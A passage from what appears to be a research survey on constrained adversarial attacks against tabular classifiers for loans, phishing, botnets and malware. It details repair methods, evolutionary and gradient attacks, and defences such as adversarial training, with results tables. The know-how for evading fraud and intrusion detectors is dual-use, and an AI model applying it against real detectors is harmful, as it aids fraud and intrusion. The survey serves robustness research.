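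It is much weaker evidence that rules in general offer no protection. On the bank data, the rules from Valiant's algorithm detected only 7.9% of impossible records, so an attack could ignore most of the real restrictions and still comply with the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran CaFA on the bank data with denial constraints of increasing quality. When the constraints had an F1 score of 13%, the feasible success rate was about 78%, the same rate at which TabPGD with CWL0 fooled the network without any rules. When the F1 score reached 80%, the feasible success rate was about 30%.

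This fall has at least three possible causes, so it may support the 2021 conclusion less strongly than it appears to. The better rules may exclude real adversarial examples, which would be true protection. The repair may fail where a better one would succeed. The rules may also reject records that could really occur, as they do for 11.7% of unaltered clients.

The detailed results suggest that the repair caused much of this drop. With the 5,000 constraints, 33.6% of the records from TabPGD with CWL0 still broke a rule after repair, and another 39.1% obeyed the rules but did not fool the network. The share of records that fooled the network, whether compliant or not, fell from 78.1% before repair to 44.7% after it, so Z3 undid the misclassification in at least a third of all cases. A search that took the network into account might have found other compliant records that still fooled it. The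 drop from 78% to 30% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much these rules protect this network.

### Eleven phishing pages

To test directly whether altered vectors were possible, Ben-Tov and colleagues collected 11 real phishing pages that their network had detected and tried by hand to produce pages matching the altered vectors from each attack. They succeeded for up to 6 of the 11 pages (about 55%), and those pages evaded the network. Ordinary PGD and PGD with repair under rules from Valiant's algorithm both did worse.

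In this test, CaFA without the mined denial constraints, which simply changed few features by small amounts, did at least as well as the full system. The researchers found that the mined set included coarse relations, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but lacked subtler ones among the shares of different kinds of links. A vector repaired under these rules could still be impossible.

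The experiment used only 11 pages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths, and a modest benefit from the rules could easily have gone undetected. But it is the only one of these experiments that doesn't depend on a list of rules to decide what is possible. It suggests that a high score on golden constraints may not lead to more attacks that work in practice.

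### CaFA on kernel machines

By late 2026, other researchers were using CaFA to compare types of model. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, studied models that classify a record by its similarity to the training records. The prediction is a weighted sum

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

where K measures similarity and training sets the weights α. They attacked two such models, kernel ridge regression and a recursive feature machine, which also learns how much each feature should count towards similarity. The table gives accuracy in per cent after repair, for three values of the limit ε.

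| Data | ε | Neural network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.01 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 63.5 |
| Phishing | 0.03 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Phishing | 0.075 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Bank | 0.01 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| Bank | 0.03 | 80.8 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Bank | 0.075 | 64.6 | 85.9 | 70.8 |
| Adult | 0.01 | 64.2 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| Adult | 0.03 | 61.3 | 45.4 | 33.7 |
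| Adult | 0.075 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.4 |

Kernel machines had mixed results against the neural network on the phishing and bank data. The recursive feature machine was more robust than the network on phishing at every limit, but less robust on the bank data at the two smaller limits. Kernel ridge regression was more robust than the network on the bank data but less robust on phishing at the same two limits. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless conclude that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks on both datasets, and less robust on Adult.

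The bank results are also hard to interpret because only about 12% of the clients bought the service. A model that predicted "no" for every record would be about 88% accurate under any attack, so an accuracy of 86% may show only that the model rarely predicts "yes".

Yadav and colleagues also leave out the violating records instead of counting them as failed attacks, so these figures are not robust accuracies in the usual sense, and each model's figure covers a different selection of records. This probably explains why the network's accuracy on the bank data rose from 87.8% before the attack to 90.3% after the TabPGD stage at the smallest limit. A fairer comparison would use the same records for every model and report how many of the attacks on each one broke the rules.

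## Repair steps inside the attack, 2024 to 2026

CaFA's solver runs only after the attack has finished, and on the bank data it undid the misclassification in at least a third of cases. If the repair runs after every gradient step instead, the next step starts from the repaired record and can recover progress toward misclassification that the repair undid. FENCE did this in 2019 for hand-built families of features. From 2024 on, researchers extended the idea to more kinds of rule. Some of their methods guarantee that the final record obeys the rules, while others only bring it close to obeying them.

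### Recomputing equations in CAPGD

Simonetto and colleagues presented constrained adaptive projected gradient descent (CAPGD) in 2024 as a stronger version of C-PGD. It keeps C-PGD's penalties and its repair operator. After every step, the operator recomputes any feature that a rule defines as a formula of other features.

In the earlier loan example, the instalment on 10,000 was 332.14. Suppose a gradient step raises the amount to 10,500 and the instalment to 335. The operator replaces 335 with the formula's value, about 348.75, so the step's change to the instalment is lost.

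The gradient treats the amount and the instalment as independent, which can send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss rises by 0.10 when the amount grows by 100, and falls by 0.05 when the instalment grows by 1. The gradient then points towards a larger loan. But the operator adds 3.32 to the instalment for every extra 100 in the amount, which lowers the loss by 0.166. The net effect is a fall of 0.066, so the attack should have made the loan smaller.

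### Step sizes and starting points

C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not they are working. CAPGD starts with a step of 2ε, twice the distance limit, and halves it at set checkpoints if either of these conditions holds:

- the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

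With the usual ten steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. CAPGD also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.

The attack runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the distance limit. The original record satisfies all the rules, but a search from there can get stuck among vectors that violate them. The random start gives the attack another chance to succeed.

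Simonetto and colleagues removed these components one at a time. The table shows TabNet's robust accuracy in per cent, so a higher number means a weaker attack.

| Data | Full CAPGD | No repair | No adaptive steps | Original start only | Random start only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 19.3 | 19.2 | 34.4 | 29.7 | 27.6 |
| Loans | 6.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 33.1 |
| Intensive-care patients (WiDS) | 10.2 | 10.1 | 42.3 | 17.5 | 20.7 |

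The repair operator made a difference only on the loan data. The rules for web addresses are inequalities and if-then conditions, so the operator has nothing to recompute, and the same is probably true of the patient data. On those two datasets, CAPGD relies on the penalties to enforce the rules, and its adaptive steps matter most.

### CAA and the botnet data

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), from the same study, runs CAPGD on every record and then runs the evolutionary attack MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. A final check accepts a result only if it fools the model, obeys the rules and stays within the distance limit. This check is needed because CAPGD's last repair can push a record past the limit.

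The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five types of network at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. STG is a network that learns which features to use.

| Data | Attack | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | none | 93.6 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| Web addresses | CAPGD | 10.9 | 12.6 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 19.3 |
| Web addresses | CAA | 8.9 | 10.8 | 49.5 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
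| Loans | none | 69.5 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Loans | CAPGD | 27.1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 55.5 | 6.3 |
| Loans | CAA | 7.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 0.4 |
| Botnets (CTU) | none | 95.3 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| Botnets (CTU) | CAPGD | 95.3 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| Botnets (CTU) | CAA | 95.3 | 94.0 | 40.8 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| Patients (WiDS) | none | 75.5 | 77.5 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| Patients (WiDS) | CAPGD | 48.0 | 61.8 | 51.4 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
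| Patients (WiDS) | CAA | 45.9 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 63.8 | 5.3 |

On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, CAPGD had no effect on any network. Such a result can make a network look more robust than it is. Testing TabNet with gradient attacks alone would have put its robust accuracy at 96.1%, but MoEvA2 reduced it to zero.

As in the 2023 study, longer evolutionary search broke RLN and VIME. With 1,000 generations instead of 100, their accuracy fell almost to zero, while TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95%. Raising the distance limit from 0.5 to 5 without lengthening the search left RLN's accuracy at 94.0%. RLN's apparent robustness therefore came from the short search, not the tight limit.

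Running the gradient attack, CAPGD, before MoEvA2 saves time when CAPGD often succeeds. Against RLN on the loan data, CAA took 10 seconds and MoEvA2 alone took 50. On the botnet data, CAA was slightly slower than MoEvA2 because the time spent on CAPGD was wasted.

### Repairing compared with filtering

*FraudBench* measured how much repair inside the attack helps, using CAPGD's search on a neural network for the loan data. When the attack ignored the rules and a filter then discarded violating results, an average of 3.7 altered loans both changed the model's prediction and obeyed the rules. When the program instead overwrote the instalment after every step, the average rose to 2,071.0, although 22% of the altered loans still broke another rule.

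The number rose again, to 2,832.3, when the attack also left alone the features that a borrower cannot change, and every altered loan then complied. This is probably because some of the remaining rules, such as the one that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts, concern records that only a credit bureau can edit, so an attack that leaves those records alone cannot break the rules between them.

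Freezing features had the opposite effect on a dataset of online payments. Restoring valid one-hot codes after each step raised the count from 0 to 93.7, and freezing features then cut it to 4.3. The features the attacker could still change had much less influence on that model's predictions.

### A layer that computes bounds

CAPGD's operator works only on rules that define one feature as a formula of the others, so it cannot repair violations of "host name length ≤ address length". In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) built a repair step for any consistent set of linear inequalities. They designed it as the last layer of a generative model, a network that produces artificial records resembling real ones.

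The layer goes through the features in a fixed order and moves each value to the nearest one the rules allow. A value that looks acceptable can still leave no valid choice for a later feature. To prevent this, a program works backwards through the order in advance, eliminating one feature at a time and deriving the limits this places on the others.

Suppose every address in a dataset starts with "https://", which takes 8 characters, and no address is longer than 60. If h is the length of the host name and w the length of the address, the rules are:

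- h + 8 ≤ w
- w ≤ 60

An attack has produced h = 55 and w = 40. Suppose the layer handles h first. A valid w must be at least h + 8 and at most 60, and such a number exists only if h + 8 ≤ 60. Eliminating w therefore gives a new inequality, h ≤ 52. The repair is then:

1. Clip h from 55 to 52.
2. Compute the bounds on w, which are now 60 from below and 60 from above.
3. Set w to 60.

Without the derived inequality, the layer would have left h at 55, and w would have had to be at least 63 and at most 60.

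If the layer handles w first, it leaves w at 40, which is within the limit, and clips h to 32. Both (52, 60) and (32, 40) obey the rules, but a detector that reacts mainly to long host names may treat them very differently. Neither is the nearest compliant point by ℓ2 distance, which is (43.5, 51.5). The layer guarantees only that no other compliant record is at least as close to the altered one in every feature.

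Elimination also solves a problem with recomputing features in a single pass. In an earlier example, a lender capped the instalment at 11.1% of income, or 333 on an income of 3,000. With a fixed rate and term, the instalment is 0.033214 times the amount, so eliminating the instalment from the constraints limits the amount to just under 10,026. The layer applies this limit before it computes the instalment, so it never has to go back and change the amount.

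The number of inequalities can grow quickly because the program combines every lower bound on the eliminated feature with every upper bound. Ten of each produce 100 new inequalities. If half of those are lower bounds on the next feature and half are upper bounds, eliminating it produces 2,500, and a third round with the same split produces more than 1.5 million. However, many of these may be redundant, Stoian and colleagues' datasets had at most 31 rules, and the elimination runs only once for each rule set.

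### Generative attacks

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, used the layer in attacks. They trained a generator that takes a real record and returns an altered one, with the loss

L = L_gen − α · L_adv + β · ‖δ‖

where L_gen is the generator's usual loss, L_adv is the target classifier's loss and δ is the change to the record. The weights α and β set the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original.

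The researchers tried the layer both during training and as a way to repair the output of an already trained generator. Gradients can pass through the layer, so a generator trained with it can learn how the repair affects the classifier's output. CAPGD's gradient does not include this effect.

Only one of the four generators tested, a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), raised the classifiers' error rates by much. The table gives the percentage of records on which each attack on RLN produced a compliant, misclassified result within the limit. The WGAN column shows the best of its versions with and without the layer.

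| Data | Errors without attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 4 | 94 | 83 | 86 | 73 |
| Patients (WiDS) | 19 | 45 | 41 | 45 | 17 |
| Credit (HELOC) | 28 | 27 | 32 | 99 | 93 |
| Faulty steel plates | 24 | 23 | 25 | 92 | 73 |

C-PGD's 94% on web addresses is hard to reconcile with the CAPGD study, where C-PGD lowered RLN's accuracy on the same kind of data only from 94.4% to 92.8%. The trained networks differed, but the gap is very large. It is another sign that C-PGD's poor results elsewhere come partly from its implementation, and it weakens the case that CAPGD is the stronger attack.

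On the credit data, using the layer only as a final repair raised WGAN's success rate against RLN from 31% to 93%, while training with the layer gave only 46%. Against TabTransformer, training with the layer gave 95% and the final repair 73%, so neither use was consistently better. The RLN result shows that a final repair can preserve an attack even without information about the classifier, although PGD's results rarely survived such repairs in earlier studies.

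The main advantage of a generator is speed. Training WGAN took about 1 to 25 minutes, depending on the dataset and on whether training included the layer. Once trained, WGAN produced its altered records in at most 0.16 seconds, whereas MoEvA2 needs thousands of queries for every record.

### Rules with "or"

Linear inequalities allow each feature a single range of values, given the values of the others. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the layer to rules that join linear inequalities with "or". A feature can then have several separate ranges, and the layer moves an invalid value to the nearest edge of one of them.

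For example, loans in the Lending Club data run for 36 or 60 months. With terms bounded between 36 and 60, the rule "term ≤ 36 or term ≥ 60" allows only those two values. The layer changes a term of 45 to 36 and a term of 50 to 60. An attack that takes small steps from 36 could still get stuck there, as with the gaps between permitted values described earlier.

Elimination now has to keep track of alternatives. Suppose a feature x must satisfy three rules, where a, b, c and d are features that come earlier in the order:

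- x ≥ a
- x ≤ b or x ≥ c
- x ≤ d

A valid x exists only if a ≤ d, and either a ≤ b or c ≤ d. The program adds these conditions to the rules for the earlier features. As with plain inequalities, the number of rules can grow faster than any fixed power of the original number.

The layer guarantees compliance with any consistent set of such rules. It also keeps each feature as close to its original value as the values already chosen allow. It still treats features as real numbers and cannot express the full instalment formula.

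Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on generators of artificial data, not on attacks. They ran five generators on five datasets. Without the layer, more than half of the records broke a rule in 13 of the 25 cases. The layer reduced every violation rate to zero. Enforcing only the linear rules sometimes increased violations, and for one generator on the loan data the rate rose from 70.4% to 81.9%. Generating 1,000 loans took 0.14 seconds with the layer and 1.54 seconds with a program that discarded and replaced invalid loans.

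When rules include both equations and inequalities, the order of repairs matters. Suppose an instalment cannot exceed 11% of income, which is 341 for an income of 3,100. An attack has raised the loan to 10,500 but left the instalment at 332.14. Repairing the inequality first changes nothing, because the instalment is still under the limit, but recomputing the instalment then raises it to 348.75 and breaks the limit. If a program recomputes the instalment first, it can then satisfy the inequality by raising the stated income to 3,170.45. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in a test, where repairing the inequalities before the equations can bring back violations that an earlier repair had removed.

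### Multipliers in place of fixed penalties

Constraint layers depend on linear rules. Nishad and colleagues cover any rule of the form g(x) ≤ b for which g has a gradient, but their method enforces it only approximately. They use an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimisation. For a single broken rule with violation v = g(x + δ) − b, the attack minimises

½‖δ‖² + λv + ½ρv²

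Here ρ is the weight of an ordinary squared penalty, and λ is a multiplier that increases by ρv after each step, so the longer a rule stays broken, the harder the method pushes towards compliance. The attack treats "the model must make an error" as another rule.

Suppose a feature has to rise by at least 1, so that v = 1 − δ, and ρ is 1. With λ = 0, the minimum is at δ = 0.5, which breaks the rule, and with a fixed penalty δ would stay there. Instead, the multiplier λ grows to 0.5, which moves the minimum to δ = 0.75. In the next round λ grows to 0.75, which moves the minimum to δ = 0.875. δ approaches 1 without reaching it. In the real attack, each round takes only one gradient step, and ρ can also increase.

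Nishad and colleagues built two versions. CAPX searches for one change δ that works on many records, and CAPx, with a lowercase x, finds a separate change for each record. The table gives success rates in per cent, counting only compliant results. ConAML is an older method for finding a shared change under linear rules.

| Data | CAPX, shared | ConAML, shared | CAPx, short run | MoEvA2, short run | CAPx, long run | MoEvA2, long run |
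|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.9 | 0 | 45.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 69.4 |
| Network intrusions | 58.3 | 10.3 | 83.8 | 63.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Medical devices | 75.4 | 35.1 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Water treatment | 49.6 | 10.7 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Water distribution | 12.2 | 1.1 | 25.6 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

The instalment formula may explain why a shared change almost never worked on loans. At 1% a month, adding 500 to a loan raises the instalment by 16.61 over 36 months but by 11.12 over 60 months, so no single δ that adds 500 can satisfy the formula for both terms.

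CAPx did better than MoEvA2 in the short runs, but it lost most of its lead in the long runs, where MoEvA2 also had a larger population and was clearly ahead on loans. CAPx was still much faster, taking about 5 to 8 milliseconds per step on the other four datasets, compared with more than 550 for MoEvA2. The results for the two water plants are weak evidence about compliance, because the only rule there was a weighted sum learned from the data.

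### Guaranteed compliance for existing attacks

Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025) present Tabular Constraint Guaranteed Evasion (TCGE) in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*. The algorithm applies as much of an existing attack's change as the rules allow. It accepts linear and non-linear rules as well as correlations between features. They tested it in four domains, with and without full access to the model, and report that it was more effective and faster than an attack designed for constrained tables.

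They describe the resulting examples as guaranteed to be both valid and evasive. The algorithm can plausibly guarantee compliance, since it can always fall back on the original record, but it cannot guarantee evasion for every record. Some models have no compliant adversarial example within the limit, as with the toy phishing detector.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds random noise to real records in many small steps. Once trained, it can move an unrealistic record towards the patterns in the real data.

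Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, use such a model for repair in a method called CARDIFF. The attack alternates between a few steps of PGD and a few steps of noise removal. After each noise-removal step, it also moves the record in the direction that most quickly reduces

Φ(x) = c₁(x)² + … + c₆(x)²

where each c measures how far the record is from satisfying one of six loan rules. The method requires smooth functions, so it suits equations such as the instalment formula. If-then rules and categories need a smooth approximation first. Compliance is approximate, and a record that starts too far from the real data may settle at a point where the rules still don't hold.

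| Attack on loans | Robust accuracy (%) | Average violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CARDIFF had by far the lowest average violation, 1.8, and fooled the model more often than PGD. But that average could mean that every loan breaks the constraints slightly, or that most comply and a few break them badly. The accuracy figures also seem to count violating loans as successful attacks, since PGD's results on this kind of data almost never comply. These results therefore don't show how many compliant attacks CARDIFF found. CAPGD's high violation is surprising, because the attack recomputes equations after every step.

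*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model and no written rules. It first groups the features of network flows by correlation, using the distance √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between two features. It treats features outside the groups as relatively independent and makes adversarial changes only to these. At each noise-removal step, a gradient attack such as PGD alters them, and the diffusion model then moves the whole flow back towards realistic traffic.

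The method does not guarantee that its outputs obey the rules. The distance between two features ranges from 0 for a correlation of 1 to 2 for a correlation of −1, so the method can treat exact opposites as independent, even though changing one requires changing the other. In NSL-KDD, the rates of connections to the same service and to different services are such a pair. Rules can also link weakly correlated features. For example, the minimum packet length can never exceed the mean. Removing noise can also change every feature, so the result may no longer describe the same hostile flow.

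Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three traffic datasets, changing 16 to 30 of the 39 to 78 features in each. Its success rate was up to 29.93% higher than that of ordinary gradient attacks. It also made the altered flows harder for two detectors of adversarial examples to recognise. The detectors' AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell by up to 0.267 and 0.534. Both results concern evasion and resemblance to real traffic, but a flow can resemble real traffic and still break a protocol rule.

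### Comparing the repair methods

Repair often takes little time compared with the search around it. For instance, Silva and colleagues found that restoring valid categories added little to the running time of attacks that only query the model. In the table, "compliance" means compliance with the rules given to the method, whether or not those rules are sound.

| Method | Rules it handles | Compliance | Knowledge of the model | Main cost |
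|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENCE | Equations, ratios and ranges within feature families | Exact if there are no loops or conflicting bounds | Gradients | One pass of formulas per step |
| Primary features | Values permitted with each protocol | Partial | Gradients | One check per change |
| DPLL after the attack | Learned clauses over categories and bins | Exact if the freed features allow a repair | None during repair | Search that can grow exponentially with the freed features |
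| Gurobi after PGD | Linear rules and some non-linear ones | Exact if the solver finds a solution | None during repair | One solver run per record |
| C-PGD | Convex penalties, and equations by recomputation | Approximate | Gradients | One gradient per step |
| MoEvA2 | Every rule in its penalty language | Not guaranteed, but checked | Output probabilities | About 10,000 queries per record or more |
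| CaFA | Mined clauses that compare numbers or categories | Exact if Z3 finds a repair | Gradients for the attack, none for the repair | Mining, then several Z3 calls per violating record |
| CAPGD | Equations by recomputation, other rules by penalty | Exact for equations without loops, otherwise approximate | Gradients | About ten steps from each of two starting points |
| CAA | Same as CAPGD and MoEvA2 | Not guaranteed, but checked | Gradients and output probabilities | MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD fails |
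| Linear constraint layer | Linear inequalities over real numbers | Guaranteed if the rules are consistent | None during repair | Elimination in advance, then fast |
| Layer for "or" rules | Linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" | Guaranteed if the rules are consistent | None during repair | Elimination in advance, which can grow very large |
| CAPX and CAPx | Rules with gradients | Approximate, but checked | Gradients | Hundreds of gradient steps |
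| TCGE | Linear, non-linear and relational rules | Guaranteed, according to its developers | Depends on the attack it is added to | Little extra time reported |
| CARDIFF | Smooth equations | Approximate | Gradients | Training a diffusion model, then repeated noise removal |
| NetDiffuser | No explicit rules | No guarantee | Gradients | 18 to 53 minutes of training, then up to 23 minutes per 2,000 flows |

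## Defences and tests with the rules enforced, 2022 to 2026

A system can reject any record that breaks a rule, which stops attackers who ignore the rules. In the 2022 experiments of Simonetto and colleagues, this would have blocked all of PGD's attacks on the botnet detector but none of MoEvA2's.

The benefit of enforcing the rules also depends on how easy they are to satisfy by accident. An older decision-tree attack that ignores the rules fooled a random forest on 52.0% of malware files and 11.3% of web addresses. Rejecting inputs that break the rules cuts the malware rate to zero but the web address rate only to 8.5%, because 84% of the altered addresses happened to comply.

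A monitor can't enforce immutability or any other rule that compares a record with its original, because it receives only the altered version. It also rejects real customers' records if the rule set is incomplete, as the one mined from a bank's data for CaFA was.

### Retraining and engineered features

Simonetto and colleagues tested two ways of changing the model itself. One was adversarial retraining. They ran MoEvA2 on training records that the model classified correctly, kept the altered version of each record that fooled the model most, and retrained the model on these versions. They then attacked the retrained model with a distance limit four times the one used to make the training examples.

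The other defence adds features whose rules are hard for an attack to satisfy. For two existing features with values a and b, the new feature is

e = (a ≥ mean of a) XOR (b ≥ mean of b)

XOR, or "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 75,000. An applicant with an income of 60,000 who asks for 14,900 has e = 0, because both amounts are below average. If an attack raises the loan to 15,100, it must also change e to 1. The value of e jumps at the mean and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient can't be used to predict the change.

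The table shows MoEvA2's success rate in per cent, counting only compliant results.

| Data and model | No defence | Retraining | Engineered features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.48 | 82.00 | 80.43 | 77.43 |
| Botnets, neural network | 100 | 0.80 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Loans, random forest | 41.51 | 3.90 | 19.73 | 0.77 |
| Botnets, random forest | 5.41 | 4.67 | 6.63 | 4.67 |
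| Malware, random forest | 39.30 | 37.69 | 28.52 | 28.98 |
| Web addresses, random forest | 31.89 | 22.14 | 20.99 | 15.94 |

Both defences almost eliminated successful attacks on the botnet network, but the loan network remained highly vulnerable. Retraining the loan network worked better with examples from a stronger attack. With equal numbers of examples, retraining on MoEvA2's lowered MoEvA2's success rate to 85.20%, while retraining on those from the weaker C-PGD lowered it only to 94.90%.

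The results for engineered features are probably too favourable. A lender's own program computes e from the application, so the new rule does not restrict the loan amount or income a borrower can submit. An attack could satisfy the rule by recomputing e after every change.

The distance limit may also explain part of the effect. Simonetto and colleagues kept the number of pairs below a quarter of the number of features. For the 756 botnet features, this appears to mean 171 pairs, formed from the 19 most important features. If only one of the 19 crosses its mean, all 18 pairs that contain it flip, which makes the ℓ2 distance at least √18, or about 4.24, above the limit of 4. If the distance included the new columns, the attack could not move just one of these features across its mean, although a real botnet could.

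### Training on impossible examples

Compliant examples are slow to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured 0.002 seconds per malware example for PGD, 36 seconds for MoEvA2 and 45.3 seconds for AIMED, which edits working malware files. They asked whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, could protect a model against realistic attacks.

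For text, the unrealistic attack changed single characters ("poorly" became "pKorly"), and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD, which produced no examples that obeyed the botnet rules, and the realistic one was FENCE, whose examples all did. The table gives accuracy in per cent against the realistic attack.

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
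|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |

For botnet detection, unrealistic examples generated with PGD protected the detectors as well as realistic ones did, and they reduced performance on unaltered traffic less. For text, unrealistic examples helped only partly, and using four times as many did not make them as effective as realistic ones. For malware detection, unrealistic examples gave little or no protection, however many the researchers used.

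Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction and size of the changes. PGD and FENCE moved botnet records in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. The malware attacks moved files in different directions, and the unrealistic changes were much smaller. For text, the directions were similar, but the character changes reached a smaller part of the model's internal space.

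The perfect botnet scores show that FENCE no longer worked, but the detectors may not be robust to other attacks. FENCE is a gradient attack, and on botnet data such attacks can fail completely where an evolutionary search succeeds. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test these detectors against MoEvA2, which uses evolutionary search.

### Adversarial training and its collapses

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout training because the model keeps changing. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested this method on five network designs with CAA, their combination of a gradient attack and MoEvA2. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent with ordinary training, then with adversarial training.

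| Network | Test | Botnets | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | no attack | 95.3 → 95.3 | 69.5 → 73.9 | 93.6 → 93.9 | 75.5 → 77.3 |
| TabTransformer | CAA | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | no attack | 97.8 → 97.3 | 68.3 → 69.5 | 94.4 → 95.2 | 77.5 → 78.0 |
| RLN | CAA | 94.1 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
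| VIME | no attack | 95.1 → 95.1 | 67.0 → 65.5 | 92.5 → 93.4 | 72.3 → 72.1 |
| VIME | CAA | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | no attack | 95.3 → 95.1 | 66.4 → 15.6 | 93.3 → 94.3 | 77.7 → 62.6 |
| STG | CAA | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 50.3 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | no attack | 96.0 → 0.2 | 67.4 → 0.0 | 93.4 → 99.5 | 79.8 → 98.4 |
| TabNet | CAA | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

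On the malware data, every network stayed at 92% or above under attack, with or without adversarial training.

Adversarial training raised RLN's accuracy under attack on the loan data from 0% to 63%, one of the largest gains, without reducing its accuracy on unaltered applications. But STG became much less robust on the loan data, and TabNet stopped working on both the loan and botnet data. These results, from Simonetto and colleagues' own table, contradict their statement that adversarial training improved robustness in all cases.

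The accuracy figures seem to measure recall, the share of the class an attacker would want to disguise that a model detects. The figures without an attack match those that a later study by the same group reports as recall. TabNet's 0.2% on botnets therefore probably means that it labelled nearly all traffic harmless. Only 0.7% of the records are hostile, so such a model could still be more than 99% accurate overall. Conversely, a model that flagged everything would score 100% with or without an attack, so TabNet's 98.4% on patients needs a check for false alarms before it counts as an improvement.

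The benchmark also added artificial records to the training data. The simplest method, CutMix, builds a record by taking half its features from one real record and half from another of the same class. It was the best choice in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network. Mixing two loans this way would usually break the instalment formula, so CutMix's results are further evidence that useful training examples need not obey the rules.

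Examples used to test a model's robustness need to obey the rules. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that follow them. A developer who picked a model by the first measure could easily pick one that is vulnerable to attacks that follow the rules.

Training can also start from the raw data. A fraudster who cuts a payment from 900 to 300 also changes the card's total spending for the day, which the bank's software computes. In Melo's work on card fraud, such features are recomputed after each attack during training, so the model learns from the values the altered payment would produce. This requires access to the bank's feature-engineering code but no separate list of rules for the computed features.

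### Models that learn from examples in their input

Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance, often on artificial tables. To classify a record, the model receives it together with a set of labelled examples, called the context, and needs no further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, against CAA, with the rules enforced. The table gives recall in per cent before and after the attack.

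| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as boosted trees and much more vulnerable than STG. A gradient attack alone would have made TabICL look more robust than it was on web addresses, where CAPGD left its recall at 82.9%. An attacker may not need access to the foundation model, since altered loans made to fool VIME lowered TabPFNv2's recall to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did.

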